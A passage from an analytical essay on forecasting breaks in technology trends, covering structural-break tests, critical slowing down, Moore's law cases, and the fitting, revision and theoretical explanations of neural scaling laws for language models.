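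These tests usually skip the first and last 15 per cent of the record, because a break there leaves too few points on one side. This is a serious weakness for forecasters, who care most about the last few years. But forecasters can safely ignore many small breaks. Boot and Pick (2017) show that allowing for a small break can make forecasts worse, because the new slope has to be estimated from less data. In a large set of economic records, they found that breaks big enough to matter for forecasting were much less common than breaks in general.

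In the technology cases, the data seldom departed from the trend before the break. Moore said in February 2003 that processor performance showed no sign of slowing and might even have sped up. Disk density was still growing at its usual rate the year before it slowed. There were also false alarms, such as the years when sequencing costs stayed flat before dropping sharply in 2015.

### Critical slowing down

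Ecologists have looked for warnings in the scatter around a trend instead of its slope. *Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) reviews systems with a tipping point, beyond which a small push sends them into a different state. As many such systems approach the tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. The effects of each disturbance last longer and accumulate, which raises the variance. Successive measurements also become more alike, so the autocorrelation rises.

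*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* gives the standard model, in which disturbances fade at rate α, which reaches zero at the tipping point. If random shocks have size σ, the variance is σ²/2α, and measurements one time unit apart have a correlation of e^(−α). As α falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance quadruples and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.78.

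*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and compared it with a neighbouring lake. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Other results are mixed. *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* studied a lake that became overloaded with nutrients. Variance rose 10 to 30 years before the transition, but autocorrelation fell. The study of financial crashes found rising variability without slowing down. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the method gave no useful warning before honey bee colonies collapsed.

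The method works only if the system has a stable state it returns to and is pushed towards the tipping point slowly compared with its recovery. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) gives the example of a sudden increase in fishing, which can push a fish population past its threshold without warning. A large random shock can do the same.

The record also has to be long. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of a major ocean current, calculates that it can take 50 years of data to detect the change in variance and about 75 to detect the change in autocorrelation. Even then, the warning may come too late to help, because *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in some systems the signals emerge only very close to the tipping point.

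A fitted technology trend probably fails the first condition. If costs follow a random walk, shocks never fade, so α is zero from the start. The scatter around a fixed line keeps growing, and neighbouring points stay highly correlated, even while the trend is holding. The ecologists' indicators could therefore give a permanent alarm. The limits in these cases were not obviously tipping points either. For example, the trade-off that disk engineers faced could slow progress without first making the trend unstable.

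### Signs against cases

A switch to a new measure has been the least useful warning, because it usually comes late. Disk makers relied on extra disks per drive after density had stalled. Packages with several pieces of silicon became important to chip makers when density was already growing more slowly. Moore complained in 1995 that people applied his law to "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that gave a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A new measure is therefore a good reason to check whether the trend in the old one has already broken.

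In the table, a hit means the sign appeared before the break, a miss means the break came without it, and "late" means it appeared during or after the break. A false alarm means the sign appeared but no break followed within about a decade. A dash means the sign doesn't apply or there is too little evidence to tell.

| Trend or law | Nearby limit | Bend in the data | Rising effort | New measure | New source of progress |
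|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per product, slower from 1975 | Hit | Miss | – | – | Hit |
| Transistors per product, 1975 to about 2015, no break | False alarms | – | False alarm | – | False alarms |
| Clock speed, flat from 2004 | Hit | Miss | – | Miss | Hit |
| Transistors per area, slower recently | Hit | Hit | Hit, after decades of false alarm | Late | – |
| Disk density, slower from 2010 | Hit, after a false alarm | Miss | – | Late | Late |
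| Cost of a genome, faster from 2007 | Miss | Miss | – | Late | Hit |
| New drugs per research dollar, slower decline from about 2010 | Miss | Miss | Pointed the wrong way | – | – |
| Hall-Petch | Hit | False alarm | – | – | – |
| Gravity, no break | False alarm | False alarm | – | – | – |

Nearby limits have the best record of any warning sign, having come before five of seven breaks. The other two breaks were changes for the better, which a limit can't predict. But nearby limits also produced many false alarms, most of them from limits that engineers could avoid by changing the method.

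Only two of the signs, limits and changes in the source of progress, gave useful dates. Limits worked for clock speed and disk density, where engineers knew both the limit and how fast the trend was approaching it. In 1975, Moore expected the slope of his trend to change because one source of progress was exhausted, and new sequencing methods allowed the US genome institute to set a five-year cost target that proved about right. Rising effort indicated only that progress would slow if funding stopped growing. Bends in the data mostly helped date breaks that had already happened.

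## The neural scaling laws: what was fitted and how it has been revised

Developers fit neural scaling laws to small models and use them to plan large ones. They usually train each large model only once, so an error in the curve can waste a lot of compute before anyone notices. The best-known laws for language models date from 2020, and researchers have since changed the formula, the exponents and the advice drawn from them.

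### The formula

The standard version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training run. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have. The reducible loss is the sum of A/N^α, the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β, the extra loss from its limited training.

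Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more data. If model size and data grow in the proportion that minimizes loss, the reducible loss also falls as a power law in compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β).

These exponents are small. At an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving it takes about a million times the compute (2^20). At an exponent of 0.18, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34 per cent, and halving it takes about 50 times.

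### How big should the model be?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted separate power laws to loss, with exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, three more than the Hall-Petch relation.

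The formulas that Kaplan and colleagues fitted included no minimum loss. They wrote that the trends had to level off eventually, because language is partly unpredictable, but they saw no sign of this in the data. They also recommended increasing the amount of data so slowly as compute grew that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They calculated that the two predictions would cross at about 9 × 10²³ operations, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though the crossing point could be off by an order of magnitude either way. They expected the laws to break down there or earlier, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance at that point.

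Developers have since used far more compute than that, and loss has kept falling. The contradiction came mostly from the rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which Hoffmann and colleagues overturned. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate.

| Increase in compute | 2020 rule: model size | 2020 rule: data | 2022 rule: model size | 2022 rule: data |
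|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 155-fold | 6.5-fold | 32-fold | 32-fold |

If data grows with the square root of compute, the 2020 data law allows loss to fall as compute to the power −0.0475. The compute law's exponent is almost the same, at −0.050, so the two lines barely converge.

To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model, Chinchilla, with as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, and scored 67.6 per cent on a broad exam on which Gopher had scored 60.0.

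The two groups disagreed partly because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the final loss is best when the learning rate reaches its minimum just as the run ends. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for every model. Losses measured partway through a run were therefore higher than they would have been if the run had been planned to end there, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

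How people count parameters also affects the fitted law. The 2020 study left out the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into numbers, which make up a large part of a small model. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced the important part of the discrepancy just by including or excluding them.

### The refit

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the formula published in 2022. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly.

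One problem was that β was rounded to 0.28 in the paper, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849. For a typical run of 100 billion tokens, this rounding makes the data term about 13 per cent too large.

The other problem was that the fitting program stopped too soon. It adjusts the parameters step by step until the improvements become negligible, but the original team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The same mistake produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that links the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

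The refit raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and β from 0.28 to 0.37. The next table compares the unrounded original with the refit at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Compute (operations) | Original formula | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹, inside the data | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 5.9 × 10²³, Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶, a thousand times Chinchilla | 1.77 | 1.86 |

Within the range of the data, the two formulas predict almost the same loss. In the last row, the original formula predicts a loss below the refit's floor. If the refit is right, no amount of compute could reach that loss. The refit's floor is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03.

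The error had little effect on practice, because Chinchilla's design relied on two other methods that didn't use the formula. At Chinchilla's scale, the flawed formula gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other methods and the refit all give about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used.

Outsiders could check this work only because the chart happened to encode the data. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most leave out details needed to reproduce their results.

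| | Papers |
|---|---|
| Surveyed | 51 |
| Gave a quantified scaling law | 45 |
| Described the training set-up | 40 |
| Defined the variables in the equation | 36 |
| Described the curve fitting | 28 |
| Shared analysis code | 19 |
| Shared scores or saved models | 17 |

Most of the papers that reported their number of data points had fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also found 15 papers that don't explain how they counted parameters or compute, and differences in how these are counted account for much of the dispute over model size.

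### Verdicts on the revisions

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Loss is a pure power law in compute (2020) | Ended at a limit of range |
| Model size should grow much faster than data (2020) | Never fitted well |
| Model size and data should grow equally (2022) | Held over the tested range |
| The published values of E, A, B, α and β (2022) | Never fitted well |
| The refitted values (2024) | None yet |

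The pure power law described the models of 2020 well, but it stopped fitting because loss has a floor, as Kaplan and colleagues had said it must. Under the refitted formula, increasing compute from 10²¹ to 10²² operations lowers total loss by 7 per cent, compared with 11 per cent under the 2020 law. Total loss can therefore fall more slowly under the newer formula despite its larger exponent, because the exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor.

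The 2020 advice on model size failed in a different way. Better-tuned runs gave a different answer at the sizes both groups had studied. No larger experiment found a point where the best balance between model size and training data changed.

Chinchilla's success is a fairly weak test of the 2022 rule. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and performed better, but nobody trained models of the sizes in between for comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best model size began to grow more slowly at the highest amounts of compute, so even their rule may recommend models that are too big. We give no verdict on the refit because it uses the same runs as the formula it corrects.

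### What a missing floor does to a forecast

In this invented example, four models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute have losses of 3.00, 2.62, 2.35 and 2.16. The table shows the results of fitting a power law to these losses with different assumed loss floors and extending it by three orders of magnitude, to a million units.

| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Largest miss on the four points | Predicted loss at a million units |
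|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.54 |
| 1.4 | 0.11 | 0.7% | 1.76 |
| 1.7 | 0.15 | Under 0.1% | 1.86 |
| 1.9 | 0.21 | 1.1% | 1.96 |

With exact data, the curve with a floor of 1.7 clearly fits best. If each measurement could be off by 1 per cent, a forecaster could hardly choose among the four curves, although their predictions range from 1.54 to 1.96. The line without a floor also continues below 1.7.

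The disagreement is even larger in compute. If the true floor is 1.7, reaching a loss of 1.86 takes a million units of compute, but the line without a floor predicts about 18,000, which is too low by a factor of about 56.

Real data show the same effect. Barkeshli and colleagues report that leaving out the floor can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. Even when a floor is included, the data may not determine its height. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard 2022 fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. Depending on the data set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

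Part of that spread came from poor optimization, because the standard procedure had missed the best fit by 2 to 180 per cent. But better optimization doesn't remove the problem. In a synthetic example, two curves both within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. I think this is the strongest reason to distrust a scaling forecast that gives only one curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of curves that fit about equally well.

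### A formula with bends in it

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can change slope, borrowed from a type of curve common in astrophysics. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f),

where y is the measure of performance, x is the quantity being scaled up and a is the limiting value. The break is at x = d. Well below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the formula is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. A positive c₁ makes the line steeper and a negative one makes it shallower. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break multiplies the formula by another such bracket and adds three constants.

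Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can fit any smooth curve if it is given enough breaks, so a good fit is not evidence that the formula is right. They therefore held back results from the largest models or data sets and tested how well each formula predicted them. Theirs gave the best forecast on 69 per cent of 72 image tasks and 75 per cent of 20 language tasks, while the runner-up was best on 14 and 10 per cent. Unlike an ordinary power law, their formula can also describe performance that gets worse before it gets better.

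The advantage is much smaller for language-model loss, which most AI forecasts extrapolate. On the benchmark's five records of this loss, a pure power law missed the held-back values by 0.6 to 1.7 per cent. Adding a floor reduced the error to between 0.03 and 0.17 per cent, a 10- to 22-fold improvement. Adding a break as well gave the best forecast on only three of the five, and never cut the remaining error by as much as half. Breaks are common, however, in scores on specific tasks.

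The formula's main weakness is that it can't predict a sharp break. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The slope changed abruptly at about 415 training examples, and they could predict what followed only if the fit included some models trained on at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data from about 415, practically at the break.

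The formula shows why. One order of magnitude before the break, the local exponent has already moved 9 per cent of the way to its new value if the break is gradual (f = 1), but only 0.001 per cent if it is sharp (f = 0.2), which no realistic experiment could detect. A forecaster with very precise data can therefore hope to see a gradual break coming, but could anticipate a sharp one only from knowledge of the mechanism.

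### Where one power law is enough

Barkeshli and colleagues find that a single power law with a floor describes loss very well when only the data or only the model size varies. When only the data varied, its squared errors were 50 to 100 times smaller than those of an exponential curve. But they find that the formula combining model size and data often fits noticeably worse than a small neural network trained to predict the loss.

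The combined formula assumes that size and data act separately, so doubling the data lowers the loss of a small model by the same amount as that of a large one. *Skaling* (2026) links the two, as the 2020 formula did. When fitted to an L-shaped selection of runs, the linked formula cut the error on distant extrapolations from 9.8 to 1.6. When fitted to the full set, it cut the error only from 2.5 to 2.3, so the choice of runs can matter as much as the choice of formula.

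*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that early training is consistent with a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, as the statistics of language predict, while later training follows a steeper law with an exponent of about 1/3. Ten times the data removes 28 to 35 per cent of the reducible loss at the early slope and more than half at the later one. A forecast fitted only to the early part would therefore underestimate how much additional data reduces the loss later.

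*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss against compute as the sum of a floor and two power laws. As compute grows, the steeper term shrinks faster and the shallower one dominates, so if both terms are positive, the line above the floor can only flatten. The multiplied form used by Caballero and colleagues can also represent an acceleration.

At very small scales, a power law with a floor may be a poor summary. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) trained models on 25,000 to 3.2 million words and set five criteria for an acceptable fit before looking at the results. None of the main fits met all five. One had an r² of 0.965, but a log-linear formula described the same data better. When the researchers left out one data size at a time and predicted its result from the others, typically no more than two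 of the eight results fell within two standard deviations.

Poor training of the larger models can also cause a break. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) suggests a way to check for this. If each model's loss curve is rescaled so that compute and loss both equal 1 at the end of training, the curves for models of all sizes coincide when the models are well tuned, but not when their settings are scaled badly. A forecaster who sees a bend in the final losses can make this comparison before concluding that the law has changed.

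### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

After learning to predict text, most models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Progress here is usually measured by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which can't exceed 1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted it with an S-curve:

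R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is compute, and C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between R₀ and A. B sets how steep the rise is. Far above C_mid, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power law with exponent B.

Their largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). They fitted the S-curve to the first half of the run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and it predicted the second half closely. It put the ceiling on the pass rate at 0.645, and the actual rate levelled off near 0.65. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law gave 0.74 and the S-curve still gave 0.645.

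With B at 1.7, each doubling of compute late in the run removes about 70 per cent of the remaining gap, so performance soon nears its ceiling. But the ceiling depends on the model and method. Computing the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. A larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Treating 0.65 as a limit on reinforcement learning in general would repeat the mistake engineers made when they took the limit of one way of printing chips for the limit of Moore's law.

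A ceiling is also hard to detect early in training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before that, a formula in which each doubling of compute adds a constant amount to the score fits as well as one with a ceiling, with an average r² above 0.99 for both. The formula without a ceiling must eventually fail, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Both formulas extrapolated reliably to twice the compute in maths, but less reliably in coding and planning.

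### How far ahead have the forecasts reached?

The best-known advance forecast of a large model's loss is described in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve closely predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began but published it only when the result was known, and a laboratory whose forecast had failed would have had less reason to publish.

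Other tests extrapolated over a shorter range or predicted something easier. Hoffmann and colleagues used runs of up to 3 × 10²¹ operations to choose a model size for a run about 190 times larger, but they predicted the best size rather than the loss. The reinforcement learning forecast extrapolated by a factor of two. Caballero and colleagues report accurate extrapolations over more than five orders of magnitude for performance on specific tasks, but the results they predicted were already known. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a scaling law remains accurate.

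## Why neural scaling laws hold, and what could bend them

Chip designers knew decades ahead that Dennard scaling would end, because they understood why a switched-off transistor leaks. Nobody can yet predict the end of neural scaling laws in this way, because researchers disagree about why loss falls as a power law. But the main explanations predict different exponents and bends, so experiments can help choose between them. Progress can also slow while the law still holds, if developers run short of text, electricity, chips or money.

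### Cutting the data into smaller pieces

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat learning as approximating a smooth surface. An image or a passage of text contains thousands of numbers, but they assume the features that matter for a prediction vary in only d independent ways, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. A model with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into about N pieces and fit a simple function in each.

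1. Pieces with sides of length s fill the space when there are about s^(−d) of them, so s = N^(−1/d).
2. Within a piece, a straight-line fit misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s².
3. Loss grows with the square of the miss, and so with s⁴.
4. Loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d).

If d is 8, halving the sides takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many parameters and cuts the loss 16-fold, so the scaling exponent is 1/2.

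Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training small networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs. Four divided by the fitted exponent was very close to d, the dimension they measured inside the trained networks. The rule also worked for a simple image classifier, but it did much worse for language. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 for model size implies 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. This doesn't contradict the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit and loss can fall faster if the data have a simple structure, but it doesn't support the theory much either. Fits that include a floor make the mismatch worse, since they tend to give an exponent of about 1/3, which implies 12 dimensions.

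The theory gives a good reason why the lines are so long. With 53 dimensions, increasing the number of parameters by five orders of magnitude shortens the sides of the pieces by only about 20 per cent. A surface that is smooth at one scale is usually still smooth at a slightly finer one, so the line should continue. But because the pieces shrink so little, five orders of magnitude on the chart are a weak test of whether the surface stays smooth.

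Apart from the floor and a shortage of data, Sharma and Kaplan suggest the curve could bend if the data has a thin extra direction, like the thickness of a pancake, that only very large models can resolve. The dimension would then rise and the slope would become shallower. An increase from 12 dimensions to 16, for example, would lower the exponent from 0.33 to 0.25. In GPT-2 they found about 7 dimensions within a single passage and at least 90 across passages, so the dimension of text may well depend on scale.

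### Patterns and skills in order of importance

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) describes data as a set of independent patterns, ranked by how much of the variation each accounts for. In many natural data sets these shares, called the data's spectrum, follow a power law, with the i-th share proportional to i^(−(1+α)). A model that has learned the top n patterns misses the rest, whose shares add up to an amount proportional to n^(−α). Each extra parameter or training example lets the model learn roughly one more pattern, so loss falls with exponent α in both the number of parameters and the number of training examples.

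*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) connects this to the intrinsic dimension. Smooth functions on a d-dimensional surface have power-law spectra with α proportional to 1/d, so the two theories may partly describe the same thing. In the paper's image experiments, merging the categories left the exponent unchanged, but changing the images or adding noise to them changed it a lot, which fits an explanation based on the data.

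In the model of Maloney and colleagues, the law ends when the patterns run out. If there are M patterns, and the number of parameters N and of training examples T are both well below M, loss is proportional to

(1/N + 1/T)^α − (1/M)^α.

The last term is a constant, so anyone who fits a floor along with the exponent will absorb that term into the floor and get no warning of the break. In simulations without noise, loss suddenly dropped to zero when the training set reached M examples. With random noise in the answers, loss fell in proportion to 1/T, an exponent of 1, once both the model and the training set were larger than M. Exponents for language are well below 1, so running out of patterns would speed progress up. Maloney and colleagues are unsure whether their kind of noise is realistic for language, and they leave measuring M for language to future work.

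Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace patterns with skills, which models learn in order of how often the training text requires them. If the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the same sum gives an exponent of α for model size. They automatically sorted a language model's behaviour into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the power law needed to explain the model's exponent. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports a similar power law for how often board positions occur in games played by AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself.

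The theory predicts the exponent for data less accurately. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, rare skills require much more text, and the exponent for data is α/(1+α), where α is the exponent for model size. The data exponent should therefore always be smaller. In the 2020 fits, the size exponent of 0.076 would imply 0.071 for data, but the measured value was 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "domino" model in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. This makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to published results.

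If scaling laws hold because the frequencies of skills follow a power law, the loss curve would bend wherever those frequencies stop following it. Word frequencies fall faster than a power law among the rarest words. If skill frequencies do the same, rare skills account for less of the loss than the law implies, and the curve of loss above its floor should steepen.

In all these theories, the power law comes mainly from the data. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, object that different designs trained on the same data show different power laws in their weights, so the model's structure must matter too. But their evidence is about weights. For loss, Sharma and Kaplan note that transformers, the design behind today's language models, have about the same exponent as the LSTM, an older design.

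### A cube root from the softmax function

A language model gives every possible next word a score. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by dividing each word's e^score by the sum of e^score over all words. Confident predictions require widely spread scores. For a model to be 99.9 per cent sure of one word over another, the first word's score has to be about 7 higher.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that this is enough to produce a power law, even if the data contain none. Let β be the typical spread of the scores.

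1. Errors come mostly from cases where the top two scores nearly tie. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss.
2. Training increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/β².
3. β³ therefore grows in proportion to training time, and β as its cube root.
4. Loss falls as training time to the power −1/3.

Training time here means the number of training steps, each weighted by its learning rate. If developers use similar schedules, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of training data, so halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much data.

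A small network trained on data without power laws showed the one-third slope, as long as the probabilities it had to learn were sharply peaked. So did Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from throughout training. When *Neural Scaling Universality* left the exponent free for four of these models, the fits gave 0.31 to 0.37. The two published values for the Chinchilla data, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of one third.

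The effect may not last long enough to explain the scaling laws, though. Liu and colleagues estimate that the power law begins when β reaches about 4.55 and that predicting text requires a β of at least 6.87. If β grows as the cube root of training, it goes from 4.55 to 6.87 with only 3.4 times as much training, while the scaling laws span orders of magnitude. The 6.87 is a minimum, so the true range could be longer.

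A later paper, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026), moves the cause from the output softmax to the softmax in attention heads, which is more plausible. These heads set how much each earlier word counts, and some concentrate very sharply. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore trained a model with 160 million parameters to copy another model's raw scores, which bypasses the output softmax. The spread of the output scores soon levelled off, but the spread of scores in some attention heads kept growing roughly as a cube root, and the last part of the loss curve still had a slope of about one third.

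*Neural Scaling Universality* also argues for an exponent of 1/3 for model size. Models store more concepts than they have dimensions, and the resulting interference adds a term to the loss that falls as 1/width. Layers partly average out one another's errors, which gives a second term that falls as 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, is proportional to width² × depth, so both terms fall as N^(−1/3) if the model's proportions stay fixed. With exponents of 1/3 for both size and data, the exponent for compute is 1/6, and halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute.

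In the softmax theory, the curve should bend when the spread of the scores approaches the value β* that a perfect model would need. The published formula for the loss simplifies to

loss = (c/β)·(1 − β/β*)²,

where c is a constant. When β is a tenth of β*, loss is already 19 per cent below the power law, and at half of β* it is 75 per cent below. This would be another acceleration, and a gradual one that precise measurements might detect early. But the formula covers only growth in the spread of the scores. In Pythia, the spread at the output stopped growing partway through training while the loss stayed on the one-third slope, and the theory has no full derivation for that case.

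Designers might also bend the curve deliberately. Liu and colleagues suggest using output layers that don't choose from the whole vocabulary at once and training methods that adjust the direction of the weights more efficiently.

### One third or one seventh?

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the data exponent from the text itself. Words far apart are weakly related, and a model can learn such a relation only if it is stronger than the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√D, where D is the number of tokens. If the strength of the relation falls with distance n as n^(−b), the longest context a model can use grows as D^(1/(2b)). If uncertainty about the next word falls with context length n as n^(−g), the data exponent is g/(2b).

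They measured both quantities in two collections.

| | Children's stories written by AI | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| g, from the value of longer context | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| b, from the fading of relations with distance | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The loss of small models trained on each collection fell at about the predicted rate, which is impressive for a theory with no adjustable constants. But the two predictions are only about 1.6 standard errors apart, so the experiment barely tests whether the exponent changes with the text.

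Under this theory, the loss curve should flatten as the usable context approaches the longest passage the model can read. It should also change slope earlier, when models start to use contexts longer than about 32 tokens, because the relation between words in the Wikipedia articles changes slope at that distance. Cagnetta and colleagues tested contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while leading models accept more than 100,000.

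*Neural Scaling Universality* reconciles the two exponents by assigning them to early and late training. The difference could also come from how the exponents were fitted. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore point out that the analysis of Cagnetta and colleagues ignores the irreducible loss, and leaving out that term can more than halve an exponent. Someone should fit both sets of results the same way before concluding that there are two regimes.

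| Explanation | Predicted exponent | Likely bend | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | At least 4/d for model size | Shallower, when finer detail adds dimensions | Whether an independent measurement of d gives the exponent |
| Spectrum of the data | Same as the spectrum's | Steeper, when the patterns run out | Whether the exponent follows the spectrum when the data change |
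| Skills | Depends on how quickly skills become rarer | Either way, when skill frequencies leave their power law | Whether separate skills appear suddenly, in order of frequency |
| Usable context | 0.14 to 0.19 for data | Shallower, near the longest readable passage | Whether the exponent changes with relations between words |
| Softmax | 1/3 for training time | Steeper, when scores are spread widely enough | Whether the exponent stays at 1/3 on new data but changes without softmax |

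The softmax theory currently has the best support in language models, and it is the easiest to disprove because it predicts the same exponent, one third, for nearly all data. A measured exponent near one third is still weaker evidence than it looks, since the same data can often be fit with a higher loss floor and a larger exponent. Unlike the theory of transistor leakage, none of these explanations yet predicts the amount of compute at which the curve will bend.

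### When inputs run short

A scaling law bends when a given increase in inputs lowers the loss by more or less than the law predicts. In a shortage, the law still predicts the loss correctly, but developers can't increase inputs as fast as before. The two can look identical on a chart of loss against time, just as slower production can make costs fall more slowly over time even when an experience curve still holds. If the compute exponent is 1/6, for example, reducible loss halves every three years when compute grows fourfold a year, but every six years when compute only doubles each year.

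A shortage of one input can bend the curve of loss against compute. When developers divide compute well between model size and data, the limits on each account for half of the reducible loss, according to *Neural Scaling Universality*. Suppose a developer runs out of new text and spends 64 times the compute on a bigger model trained on the same text. The half due to model size falls to a quarter of what it was, so reducible loss falls by 37.5 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent expected if the data had grown too. Even an infinitely large model couldn't remove more than half of the reducible loss. The formula in terms of size and data still holds, so a forecaster should check both inputs before concluding that the law has broken.

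The supply of text may be the nearest limit on scaling. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. But developers often train smaller models at much higher ratios, because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says that leading models use up to 100 times the usual ratio. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same text would run out at 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the compute.

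Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that up to four passes were almost as good as new text, but that the benefit of further passes shrank, eventually to nothing. Patel and Han cite evidence that training for dozens of passes on a small, carefully filtered collection works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. These results count against a strong reading of *Neural Scaling Universality*, which argues that training is limited by the number of steps and that reused text could supply them. That argument does require the text to be varied enough to begin with, and nobody has established how much variety is enough.

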